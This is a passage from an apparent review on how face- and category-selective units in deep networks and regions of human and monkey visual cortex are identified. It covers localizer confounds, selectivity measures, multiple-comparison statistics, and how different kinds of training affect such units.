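Leaving out one class at a time fails when several classes are nearly the same. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so a unit that responds only to dogs could pass as an "animal" unit, and removing any single breed would make almost no difference. The researcher would have to remove all the dogs at once to detect this.

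### A narrow comparison set

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) measured how selective units were for scenes, tools and faces, using the d′ between each category and the others in the set. A unit that responds to any small manufactured object, including cups, shoes and telephones, would get a high score for tools in such a test because it would respond less to scenes and faces.

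The best-known case in brain research is a region in the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the temporal lobe. It became known as a tool area because earlier studies had found that it responded more to tools than to animals. Downing and colleagues (2006), in *Domain Specificity in Visual Cortex*, used fMRI to compare responses to 20 categories. The region again responded more to tools than to animals, but not significantly more to tools than to fruit and vegetables, so "tool-selective" was a doubtful name for it. By contrast, the FFA, PPA and EBA each responded significantly more to their preferred category than to any of the other 19.

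Comparing the responses to a unit's top two categories is a good remedy for network units too, provided that the test includes the other categories likely to produce a strong response. For a face unit, these are bodies, animal faces and round objects; for a tool unit, they are hands, food and other things that people handle.

In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024) point out that much of the evidence for separate face and body areas comes from studies that never compared faces with bodies directly, so some of these areas might respond most strongly to people as a whole.

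### Shared shape and texture

Categories also differ in appearance. Many tools are long or pointed, while animals tend to be curvy, so an area that responds more to tools than to animals may just be responding to their shape. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, tried to remove this difference by choosing 16 animals and 16 tools, half of each round and half elongated. The round group included turtles, squirrels, steering wheels and rolls of tape, and the elongated group included crocodiles, needlefish, saws and screwdrivers.

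To check how closely the tool and animal pictures matched, the researchers passed each picture through 32 filters, covering eight orientations at four levels of detail, and averaged each filter's output within the cells of a 4 by 4 grid, which gave 512 numbers per picture. By this measure, a round tool was as similar to a round animal as to another round tool, and the same was true of elongated tools and animals.

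He and colleagues then scanned 20 people. They used a separate localizer, with tools and animals of ordinary shapes, to find two tool areas in the left hemisphere, one on the underside of the brain and one in the middle temporal gyrus. Both areas still responded more to tools than to the matched animals. Shape had a smaller effect. The area on the underside responded more to round things, and the area in the middle temporal gyrus responded more to elongated things.

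Overall shape, at least as these filters measure it, therefore doesn't explain why the areas prefer tools to animals. But animals were the only comparison, so the results would look much the same if the areas preferred inanimate objects in general.

Hu, Chun and Xu (2026), in *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, tested a combination of the two explanations. They showed 16 people spiky and stubby things, both animate and inanimate, and mapped the region that responds to spiky inanimate objects. They located the tool area separately, by the usual comparison with animals, and found that it lay entirely inside the region for spiky inanimate objects, even when they mapped that region without tools. The result also held when they used only silhouettes and when they left out elongated objects.

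This is strong evidence that the usual localizer finds tissue with a broader preference than its name suggests. That region might still respond more to tools than to other equally spiky inanimate objects, but researchers would have to compare them to find out.

Responses in visual cortex may depend on what people do with an object as well as on its shape. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, found that tools and graspable foods produced responses similar in location, strength and pattern. They suggest that apparent selectivity for food may reflect how people handle it. That would also fit Downing and colleagues' result with fruit and vegetables.

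Tests of network units can avoid this problem by including pictures that share the category's shape or texture but don't belong to it. The face units that Janini and Cichy studied responded more strongly to round objects than to angular ones, so comparing faces only with boxy objects such as cars would make these units seem more specific to faces than they are.

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* gives another reason to suspect shared structure. It describes networks trained to predict the responses of particular brain regions. Most of these networks still responded selectively to their region's preferred category even when the training images excluded it. The category must therefore share structure with the other images, and the brain regions may respond to that structure too.

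### Faces that nobody labelled

Unlabelled faces in ImageNet's photographs can make a face unit appear selective for another category. Suppose a unit responds 10 to any picture with a visible face and 1 to any other picture. If 40% of the pictures in a "clothing" superclass contain a face, and 10% of all the others do, the unit's mean response is 4.6 to clothing pictures and 1.9 to the rest. Its index for clothing is 0.42, so it passes the 2:1 test as a clothing unit.

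The same photographs would also distort a face test. If 10% of the "non-face" pictures contain a face, the unit's index for faces falls from 0.82 to 0.68. The remedy is to check every picture for faces, whatever its label, and remove the ones that have them. People can do this by eye for a localizer of a few hundred pictures, but a training set of over a million needs an automatic face detector, which will miss some faces.

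A network trained without a "face" label may still have processed many faces during training, so its face units are not evidence that face selectivity can develop without exposure to faces.

### Luck among thousands of units

If none of the 4,096 units in AlexNet's fc6 had a real preference and a researcher tested each one at p < 0.05, about 205 (4,096 × 0.05) would pass by chance. In a two-sided test, roughly half of these would seem to prefer faces and half the comparison category. If 600 units passed, chance could account for up to about a third of them.

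*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) used this threshold to look for face units and object units at the input to a network's last layer. It correlated each unit's responses with correct categorization and kept the correlations with p < 0.05. The description of this step does not mention a correction for the number of units tested.

There are two common corrections. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 4,096, or about 0.000012. It lets in almost no false positives but may miss many real preferences. The false discovery rate method, which Prince and colleagues used, is more lenient. The researcher ranks the units from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last rank k at which

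p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / 4,096

Every unit up to that rank passes. If 400 units pass, the weakest of them has a p-value below 0.005, and no more than about 20 of the 400 should be false positives.

Kanwisher insists on measuring a preference with new data because some units will appear selective by chance. The error from reusing the same images can be large. If 4,096 units had no preference and the localizer used 50 faces and 50 objects, the numbers Raman and Hosoya used, chance alone would scatter the units' measured d′ values around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A researcher who picked the top 1% of units would find an average d′ of about 0.53 on the same images, but about zero on new ones.

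Splitting the localizer in half solves this problem but doesn't remove the quirks that both halves share. If every object in the set is a car or a guitar, a unit that responds weakly to cars and guitars will look face-selective in both halves. A second image set from a different source is a better check.

Janini and Cichy retested their candidate units on two such sets and put an untrained network through the same procedure. The untrained network also yielded candidate face and scene units, but their preferences did not carry over to the new sets. The original preferences were not necessarily due to chance, since even a random filter can respond more to one particular set of faces than to one particular set of objects. Retesting on new images ruled out units that a correction for multiple tests would have kept.

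### Four measures, one network

The share of face-selective units depends heavily on the measure, even with good images and careful statistics. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four measures to one VGG16 network trained both to recognize faces and to categorize objects. They used the fLoc localizer and examined five of the network's 13 convolutional layers.

| Measure | Rule for calling a unit face-selective | Largest share of units in any layer |
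|---|---|---|
| FSI | Above 0.3 | 20% |
| d′ | Above 0.65 | At most 3% |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | Faces beat all other classes, p < 0.001 | At most 3% |
| t-tests | Faces beat each other category, p < 0.05 after correction for false discoveries | At most 3% |

The Wilcoxon test compares the ranks of the responses rather than their sizes, so a few extreme values have little influence on it.

The FSI probably let so many units through because it compares mean responses without accounting for their spread. For example, suppose a unit is silent for nearly every picture but responds with equal strength to 2% of the faces and 1% of everything else. The ratio of its means is 2:1, so its FSI is 1/3 and it passes, although its d′ is only 0.08. Units like this could be common in a late layer, where most units are silent for most pictures.

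The order changed when Lado and Dobs counted whole channels (which they call kernels). To summarize each channel's responses across the image as a single number, they tried the mean, the maximum and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared responses. Now d′ identified the most channels as face-selective, up to 35%. The mean always gave fewer face-selective channels than the other two summaries. Pooling over positions probably makes a channel's response vary less from one face picture to the next, which would raise d′.

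The share of units that are face-selective can differ widely from the share of channels, even when the same test is used for both. If four of the 256 channels in AlexNet's conv5 pass a face test at all 169 positions, the layer has 676 face-selective units. If 40 channels pass, but only at the 17 positions nearest the centre of the picture, it has 680. The share of units is 1.6% in both cases, but the share of channels is 1.6% in the first and 16% in the second. Units in the same channel share their weights, so 169 passes from one channel are much weaker evidence than one pass from each of 169 channels. A paper should report both counts and say how it pooled the positions.

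Lado and Dobs tested which measure best identifies the channels that the network needs for faces. They compared each measure's ranking of the channels in the last convolutional layer with a ranking based on lesions. The FSI came closest, but its rank correlation with the lesion ranking was only −0.29, which means the two rankings share about 8% of their variation. (The correlation is presumably negative because removing an important channel lowers performance.) The other three measures agreed fairly well with one another, but not with the FSI or the lesions.

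Lado and Dobs used each of four measures to choose 96 channels, then trained classifiers on the channels' responses to distinguish 100 people, with ten pictures of each. Accuracy was very similar for all four measures. They describe no comparison with 96 randomly chosen channels, so the similarity may only reflect that information about identity is widespread in that layer.

They also checked how well the measures agreed in trained and untrained networks. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, agreement was higher in the trained network, and it increased with depth only in that network. So a face unit in a late layer of a trained network is more likely to count as face-selective under several measures. But only the FSI showed a clear rise in the share of face-selective units with depth, so this familiar finding may depend partly on the measure. These results all come from a single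 network design.

### Hits and false alarms

A unit can score well on an average and still be a poor guide to what is in a picture. Gale and colleagues showed this by running AlexNet on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs and analysing the 721,536 it classified correctly. They compared two popular measures with the standards psychologists use to judge a detector.

The first measure, precision, is the share of a unit's 60 most activating photographs that come from a single class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an "object detector" if its precision was above 0.75. The second measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), uses the FSI formula but replaces faces with the class that has the highest mean activity, and non-faces with all other photographs.

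Most units appear highly selective when measured by CCMAS. Of the 2,239 fc7 units that Gale and colleagues examined, 1,487 scored above 0.9. For each unit, they then counted how many photographs from its best class activated it more than every photograph from the other classes did. The highest count for any unit was only 8% of the class.

Different selectivity measures gave conflicting results for one fc6 unit. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, and its CCMAS was 0.92, so by either measure it is a butterfly detector. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch butterfly photographs in the collection, and another 72 produced no response at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to the level that best balanced hits against false alarms, over 99% of the photographs above it did not show monarch butterflies.

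The CCMAS was high because most of ImageNet doesn't activate this unit. Its mean response to butterflies was 39.2, so an index of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 for everything else. That mean includes nearly 600,000 photographs that drew no response and over 100,000 that did. A superclass average can hide exceptions in the same way, because a few strong responses to the wrong things barely raise the average when most classes draw no response.

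The 99% figure depends on the rarity of butterflies, which make up 0.17% of the photographs. If a threshold lets through 90% of the butterflies and 10% of everything else, about 72,000 other photographs will pass along with some 1,100 butterflies. In a localizer with equal numbers of butterflies and other pictures, 90% of the pictures that pass the same threshold would be butterflies. Gale and colleagues are right that no unit in these layers reliably detects a class in ordinary photographs. But a unit can fall far short of that and still have a strong preference for one class, and the term "face-selective" refers only to such a preference.

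Their results also show how little different measures of a single unit's preference agree. People said they saw dogs in images generated to strongly activate one conv5 channel. The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean response was "monitor".

Some measures can't distinguish a class from its superclass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary unit that responds to pets. The test has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the dogs and the cat.

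| Proposed label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is calculated only from the pictures that activate the unit, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". "Dog" also scores as well as "pet" if we count only the pictures that fit the label. The overlap is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one. It is highest for "pet", the correct label.

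Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for any measure. One removes half of the correct labels at random, and the other adds extra labels. A reliable score should fall both times. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed both checks. The difference between mean responses, the numerator of the FSI, was not among them.

The FSI probably has the same weakness. Suppose a set of 1,050 pictures contains 50 faces, and a unit responds 10 to each face and 1 to everything else. Its FSI is 0.82. If someone relabels half the faces as non-faces, the index falls only to 0.78, because the 25 mislabelled faces are averaged with 1,000 other pictures. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit prefers faces, human faces or people should compute a measure such as the overlap for each label.

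### Removing only the face

Matching pictures for shape, texture and background is slow, and researchers can match only the properties they think of. Image-editing models allow a more direct test, in which researchers remove only the face from a picture and see whether the response falls. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) introduces BrainTRACE, a system that automates this test for the human brain.

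For each of 260 concepts, the system generates pictures that contain the concept and two kinds of picture that don't. One kind shows things that often occur with the concept, such as a beach or a wave for "person surfing". The other is an edited copy of an original picture. For "human face", the edit might replace the face with an animal's or remove it. A separate model checks that the concept is gone.

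The system then uses an encoding model to predict how each voxel would respond. It scores a voxel by how far its predicted response to the original pictures exceeds its predicted response to the most effective alternatives. This test is much harder to pass than a comparison with the average alternative, because one edited picture that still produces a strong response greatly lowers the voxel's score.

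An earlier method, which chose regions for their strong activation, found a candidate region for every concept in one participant, but 73.4% of these regions responded no more to the concept than to the hardest alternatives. The region it found for surfing, for instance, probably responded to water, people or body posture.

When Golbari and colleagues chose voxels by their specificity instead, the share of concepts with a false region fell to 23%, and the share with a supported region rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. The system named no region for the remaining concepts. Over a third of the regions it named still failed on new pictures.

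Most of the 100 voxels most specific to each classic category lay in the known areas for that category: 90% for faces, 99% for both bodies and words, and 74% for places.

Any such test depends on the quality of its edits. Golbari and colleagues found that some failures occurred because the edited pictures still contained the concept, especially when it was a broad property such as sky or reflections. The predicted responses could also be wrong, although the researchers checked the results against real scans where suitable pictures existed. They did not study network units, but the method should suit such units because a researcher can run the edited pictures through a network and record the actual responses.

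### Is a preferred category the right summary?

Ritchie and colleagues think that better tests would not be enough, because naming an area after the category it responds to most strongly is the wrong way to describe it.

A localizer with two conditions will show a large gap between faces and objects if the brain area treats them as two separate groups, but also if responses vary smoothly across all kinds of things and the localizer happens to sample the two ends. One study tested this in the face area of the fusiform gyrus, using fMRI data from three people who had viewed pictures of 720 kinds of object from the THINGS collection. Comparing nine face concepts with nine object concepts gave the classic result, a much stronger response to faces. But the responses to all 720 concepts formed one continuous, skewed distribution with no gap. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included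 animals and body parts as well as faces.

Ritchie and colleagues also propose that visual areas represent whatever properties matter for a kind of behaviour, and that some areas respond strongly to faces because faces matter so much for social interaction. Faces can help with navigation too. Someone jogging towards a woman with a dog has to judge where she is looking, how firmly she is holding the lead and whether the grass is wet. Ritchie and colleagues also object that studies of category selectivity in networks tend to reuse the same few categories, so the results confirm the old view without testing it.

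Their statistical point is sound, but it shows less than they suggest. A smooth spread of responses can still have a very narrow peak, and an area that responds most strongly to faces, animals and body parts is still selective, even if not only for faces. The spread might also look smoother than it is if some pictures of objects such as hats or glasses include people wearing them.

Broader sampling has also tended to support the familiar categories. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) set a strict standard, under which the FFA is not selective for faces if any of the images that drive it most strongly is not a face. They used network-based models of the FFA, PPA and EBA to screen about 3.5 million photographs. The photographs with the highest predicted responses were all faces,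 places and bodies respectively. These responses were predicted rather than measured in scans, and the result concerns only the highest responses. It is compatible with a gradual decline below them, as recordings from individual face neurons also suggest.

In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, Van Dyck and Dobs (2026) analyzed brain responses to hundreds of THINGS categories in three people. They derived a set of response features common to all three brains, then scored each category by how strongly it engaged the selective features, without deciding in advance which categories should stand out. Faces, bodies and scenes stood out, along with some categories that no one had previously reported. This counters the objection that face selectivity is a product of localizers that test only a few categories, but it also means that the traditional list of categories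 is incomplete.

Category selectivity and tuning to many dimensions may be compatible descriptions of the same region. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, described each brain region by its tuning to 66 dimensions derived from people's judgements of how similar objects are. They ranked 26,107 pictures by how well each matched a region's profile. Such a profile can include a strong preference for faces and still show how the region responds to everything else. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional feature tuning in category-selective areas of human visual cortex*, likewise found overlapping patterns of activity within the face, body and scene areas.

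Profiles are also more informative than category names for comparing brains with networks. When van Dyck and Dobs applied their 2026 method to the upper layers of networks, the ranking of categories by selectivity matched the brain's only moderately well. A few dimensions, mostly related to meaning, explained which categories stood out in the brain, whereas explaining this in the networks took more dimensions, most of them visual.

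## What kind of training produces face-selective units

A unit's preference for faces could come from the network's architecture, the training photographs or the training task. Researchers can change one of these, keep the others fixed and run the localizer again. They can't do this with children, who see faces from birth.

### Networks with random weights

The simplest case is a network with no training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) filled AlexNet's five convolutional layers with random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Their localizer had 200 grey-scale pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They put every picture on a scrambled background and matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces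 than to each of the other classes, with p < 0.001 in a rank-sum test and no correction for the number of units.

Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in conv5 (0.58%) passed all five comparisons. The share was nearly as large in conv3 and conv4, but almost zero in conv1 and conv2. Chance can't explain the number in conv5. If no unit had a real preference, about 22 units (43,264 × 0.0005) would pass a single comparison in favour of faces at this threshold, and fewer would pass all five.

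Baek and colleagues think that random weights are enough to produce face-selective units in a network with several layers. A conv5 unit combines signals from a large part of the picture, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, so it acts as a crude random template of light and dark areas. Among tens of thousands of such templates, a few will resemble a face by chance. To find the pattern a unit responds to, they showed the network 2,500 images of light and dark blobs in random positions and added the images together, giving more weight to those that produced a stronger response. After 100 rounds, the pictures for face units had a face-like layout.

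This explanation predicts that some categories will yield more units than others. When Baek and colleagues tested random networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found selective units for only 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. They measured how tightly each class clustered in conv5 with the silhouette index,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the typical distance between a picture's response pattern and the centre of its own class, and b is the typical distance between the centres of different classes. A high value means a compact, well-separated class. The index correlated at 0.59 with the number of selective units, and classes below 0.036 had none. Faces have an advantage because they share a simple layout, but they aren't unique. In the sample of units that the researchers studied most closely, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns.

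Baek and colleagues also report that the face units resemble face neurons in monkeys. The units responded more to upright faces than to inverted ones, and more to whole faces than to scrambled ones. Some responded equally to faces at five head angles, and others showed mirror symmetry, like cells in AL.

Two of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The units' "face-selectivity index", calculated with the d′ formula, did not differ significantly from that of 158 monkey neurons in a rank-sum test (p = 0.08), but a second test, which compares the whole distribution of values, found a difference. A unit counted as viewpoint-invariant if its responses to the five angles did not differ significantly. With only ten faces per angle, a noisy unit could pass because the sample was too small to reveal a difference.

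### A preference for faces, or for one set of pictures?

Prince and colleagues concluded the opposite, that a network needs training to develop reliable selectivity. In fc6, 14.6% of units were selective in their untrained AlexNet, compared with 35.7% in the trained one. The untrained units' preferences were also weaker, with an average t of 6.6 rather than 13.4 (a d′ of roughly 0.55 rather than 1.1), and did not carry over to the colour images.

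The two groups agree that some units in a random network pass a localizer. Prince and colleagues found far more, about 600 units, or 14.6% of fc6. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the disagreement either. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports robust selective units in dozens of trained networks. In untrained networks, selective units appeared only with a looser threshold, and their preferences did not carry over consistently to new images.

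The studies differ mainly in what counted as a new image. Baek and colleagues tested their units on four new image sets, some in colour, but all four contained only faces. The units responded more to these faces than to non-faces, but a new set may differ from the old one in brightness, background or framing, any of which could raise a unit's response. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed new objects photographed in the same way as the new faces. Prince and colleagues replaced both the faces and the objects, as did Janini and Cichy, whose untrained ResNet-50 failed the same kind of test.

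The preference in random networks is therefore real, but it seems to be specific to a particular set of pictures. This fits the template explanation, because there is no reason to expect a random template that matches a grey oval on a scrambled background to match a colour photograph of a face on a white one. The most direct check would be to measure how the conv5 units that Baek and colleagues selected respond to new faces and new objects from a single source.

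There is also a conflict over what training does. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of photographs and compared the resulting face units with those in untrained networks:

- After training on 500 ImageNet classes with no recognizable faces, the units were less selective.
- After training on the whole of ImageNet, they were also less selective.
- After training on ImageNet plus an extra class of faces, they were more selective.

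The faces in that extra class seem to have come from the experiment's own images, so the network may have been tested on faces it was trained on. The result for ordinary ImageNet is harder to explain, because Prince and colleagues found that training on the same collection roughly doubled the average t. The choice of measure can't explain the difference, since t is proportional to d′ when the number of pictures is fixed. The two groups studied different layers, used different pictures and trained their networks differently, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

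### Training without faces

ImageNet's photographs contain many unlabelled faces, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed those pictures before training. They used a face detector to filter the roughly 1.3 million training photographs, then had two people check the rest and discarded any picture in which either saw a human, primate or cartoon face. They also dropped every category with fewer than 640 pictures left, which eliminated 264 of the 1,000 categories. They trained a new AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 pictures.

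To find face units, Xu and colleagues averaged each conv5 channel's responses over all positions and compared the averages for faces and 204 object categories. They counted a channel as face-selective if it responded most strongly to faces, and significantly more than to the next-highest category. Most localizers compare faces with far fewer categories.

| Measure | Normal AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
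|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels in conv5, out of 256 | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces divided by response to the next-best category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Accuracy at picking out faces from objects | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at identifying 133 people | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | Yes | No |

Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two face-selective channels. A network can therefore develop some preference for faces without having seen any in training, but the preference is slight. A ratio of 1.29 is equivalent to an index of 0.13, far below the usual threshold of 1/3. The normal network had also trained on nearly twice as many photographs, so the lack of faces may not be the only reason for the gap.

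The screening removed human and primate faces but not the faces of other animals. The network presumably still trained on images of many dog breeds, and the face units that Janini and Cichy studied responded more to animal faces than to objects. Some of the remaining preference for human faces could come from training on dog faces.

The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. Xu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers fixed but trained a new classifier on top of them, using 250 photographs of each of the 133 people, so the classifier was trained on many faces even though the layers beneath it were not. Its success shows that features learned from objects contain enough information to tell people apart. They suggest that it did slightly better than the normal network because the normal network's responses to different faces were more alike.

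The missing inversion effect is surprising because Baek and colleagues found one in untrained networks. The results may differ because Baek and colleagues kept each position in a channel separate and selected units that responded to upright faces in a standard position, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged over positions. A template that happens to match an upright face will usually match an inverted one less well, and averaging would blur such a template. If this explanation is right, a preference for upright faces is weak evidence that a unit processes faces in a special way.

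### Monkeys raised without faces

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes a similar experiment on macaques, which were raised for a year without seeing a face. Their caretakers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers blocked the view of other monkeys. Scans showed no face patches, but areas selective for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. Later exposure to faces never produced face areas as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

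Xu and colleagues point out that the deprived monkeys still had weak and variable responses to faces in the region where face patches usually form. In an earlier experiment by Sugita, monkeys raised without faces could tell faces apart. Xu and colleagues' network similarly has a weak preference for faces but can still tell them apart. However, the monkeys' brains may have an inherited bias towards faces, which the network can't have. The network result shows that such a bias isn't needed to produce a weak preference, but it doesn't show that monkeys lack one.

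Evidence from infants is mixed. According to Arcaro and Livingstone, macaques have individual face-selective neurons by five and a half weeks, but scans first show selectivity for still pictures of faces at about 200 days. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review of the evidence on nature and nurture, cites earlier signs in people, including brain-wave responses to face-like patterns at one to four days old and face selectivity in scans at two to nine months. Arcaro and Livingstone are sceptical of some of these scans because they compared films of faces with films of scenes, which also differ in motion and simpler visual features, so the responses may not be specific to faces.

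Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections could give a newborn's brain a rough preference for faces, which experience then refines. Lu and Wang object that an infant's brain already has structured connections, so a random network is a poor model of it. Arcaro and Livingstone propose one such structure, an orderly map of the visual field present at birth. Neurons that cover the centre of gaze respond best to small, curved shapes, which gives faces an initial advantage there. On this account, experience turns a preference for curves into a preference for faces, which would explain why face patches form in consistent places and why they do not form in monkeys that never see a face.

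### Training on objects first

A network could also learn about faces by building on features it has already learned from objects. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, researchers took five networks trained on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer to separate 12,880 pictures of faces from 12,658 pictures of objects.

All five networks classified more than 97% of new pictures correctly. They also labelled 13% to 20% of pictures with illusory faces as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of pictures of ordinary objects. Turning faces upside down reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, but turning objects upside down did not.

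These networks were probably trained on images containing human faces, although the researchers describe them as having no experience of faces. The researchers' reason is that ImageNet has masked the faces in its photographs, but the masked version dates from 2021, and the standard downloadable networks were generally trained on the original photographs. Xu and colleagues screened those photographs and found that faces are common in them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a network can develop face-selective units without face labels than that it can do so without exposure to faces.

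A second experiment used networks trained on Caltech-256, a smaller image collection, with and without its animal images. The effects persisted without them, so they do not require animal faces. But the last layer had been trained on thousands of faces, most of them presumably upright, and that alone could produce an inversion effect.

### Training on faces

Telling faces from objects is a different task from telling one person from another. Galit Yovel's group at Tel Aviv University studies how networks identify individuals, and in particular how a network comes to recognize the same person from different angles. A network's responses are view-invariant if two pictures of one person from different angles produce more similar response patterns than pictures of two people from the same angle. The AM patch in monkeys comes close to this, but the "viewpoint-invariant" units in Baek and colleagues'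 random networks do not, because a unit that responds equally to every face at every angle carries no information about who is in the picture.

People rely on a particular subset of facial features to recognize someone from different views. Yovel's group found that networks trained to classify faces were sensitive to the same features, whereas networks trained to categorize objects were not. *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, by Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, reports that as a network gains experience with faces, this sensitivity develops alongside view invariance and the ability to identify people.

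These findings can be reconciled with the 69.3% accuracy of the network that Xu and colleagues trained without faces, because that figure depended on a classifier that learned from 250 pictures of each person. A classifier can combine features that individually reveal little about identity. View invariance is a stricter requirement, because the network's own responses must already group pictures by person. Learning from faces appears necessary for representing individuals in a humanlike way, although a weak preference for faces can arise without it.

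Training on faces alone may not be a good way to produce face-selective units, and objects in the training set probably matter as much as faces do. Prince and colleagues point out that a network trained without labels on only faces would learn features that distinguish one face from another. This training wouldn't discourage those features from responding to cars or chairs, and a unit that responds as much to chairs as to faces fails every localizer.

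Features learned from faces may also be of limited use for anything else. Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, found that networks trained to categorize objects in general were a better starting point for learning to distinguish cars than networks trained to recognize faces. This is evidence against the expertise hypothesis, according to which the face area makes fine distinctions within any familiar category, such as cars for a car expert. If that were right, a network trained on faces should be a good starting point for learning to distinguish cars.

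This is good evidence that learning to recognize individual faces produces specialized features, and that a car expert would do better to build on general object vision. It is weaker evidence about the brain, which may not use the most efficient arrangement. The comparison also tests only what features are useful for, so it can't show whether units that prefer faces require face-specific training. The networks trained on ImageNet without labels developed such units without that training.

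### Training without labels

Prince and colleagues found face, body, scene and word units in their main label-free network. They also found them in an AlexNet trained with a different self-supervised method and in one trained with the usual 1,000 labels. The exact task therefore seems to matter less than having a varied set of photographs to tell apart.

ImageNet's peculiar mix of categories might still be responsible. Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, used Ecoset instead and again trained without labels. Rather than run a localizer on single units, they looked for patterns shared by many units, using nonnegative matrix factorization. If R_iu is the response of unit u to picture i, the method finds a small number of components k such that

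R_iu ≈ Σ_k A_ik × B_ku

where A_ik is how strongly component k is present in the response to picture i, and B_ku is how much unit u contributes to that component. None of these numbers may be negative, so components can only add to one another and never cancel out. The researchers don't choose the categories in advance, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of a localizer.

Three of the main components responded selectively to places, faces and food, respectively. Their responses correlated at 0.4 to 0.5 with people's ratings of how prominent each category was in the pictures. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so the face component was far from a pure measure of how prominent faces were.

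Zheng and colleagues then trained networks on altered photographs. A network trained on grey-scale versions largely kept its selectivity for places and faces but not for food, which suggests that colour is important for recognizing food as a group. A network trained on objects cut out from their backgrounds categorized images about as well but did not develop robust selectivity for faces, places or food.

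They conclude that full scenes may play a crucial role. A simpler possibility for places and faces is that cutting out the main object also removes the room behind it and the person holding it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding cut-out faces to the training set.

### Adding language

A label such as "trout" ignores the person holding the fish, but a caption will often mention them. Captions might therefore give a network more reason to represent people. Lu and Wang's further training of a ResNet-50 with captions tests this. One model wrote a caption for each ImageNet photograph, another summarized the caption's meaning in 768 numbers, and the ResNet-50 learned to predict these numbers as well as the label, by minimizing

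L = L_classification + 100 × L_language

The factor of 100 kept the two parts of the error similar in size. Accuracy on the labels stayed at 76.1%, so any change in the units didn't come from better or worse object recognition. The share of selective units in the same late layer rose for every category.

| Preferred category | Labels only | Labels and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.0% | 7.0% |
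| Bodies | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Places | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Words | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The selective units also became more evenly spread across image positions. CLIP, a network trained to match hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions, differed from the original ResNet-50 in the same ways.

Lu and Wang found that the average selectivity index fell as the number of selective units rose, and concluded that language broadens the tuning of units. But the average could fall without any unit becoming less selective, because it covers only the units that pass the test, and that group has changed. If 2% of units have an index of 0.5, and training on captions doesn't change them but makes another 5% pass with an index of 0.2, the average falls to 0.29. Units this weakly selective would pass easily, since with 72 pictures per category a d′ of about 0.33 is enough. Following the units that were selective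 beforehand through the extra training would show whether their preference for faces weakened.

A further complication is that the network with captions had more training than the one it was compared with. Lu and Wang describe no copy that received the same amount of further training on labels alone, and CLIP can't serve as this control because it learned from different photographs.

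## Comparison with recordings from face-selective neurons

Many kinds of training produce units that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, but this is the crudest property of a face neuron. Neuroscientists have also measured how neurons in the face patches respond when a head turns, the eyes are farther apart or the forehead is darker. Researchers can show a network the same pictures and check whether its face units respond similarly.

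### Four monkey experiments on network units

Raman and Hosoya did this for four experiments on the patches ML, AL and AM. Their main network, AlexNet-Face, has AlexNet's architecture, but they trained it on millions of photographs to tell 2,622 people apart. It identified the right person in 73% of new photographs. They studied only the units with an FSI above 1/3 in each of its seven layers, from conv1 to fc7.

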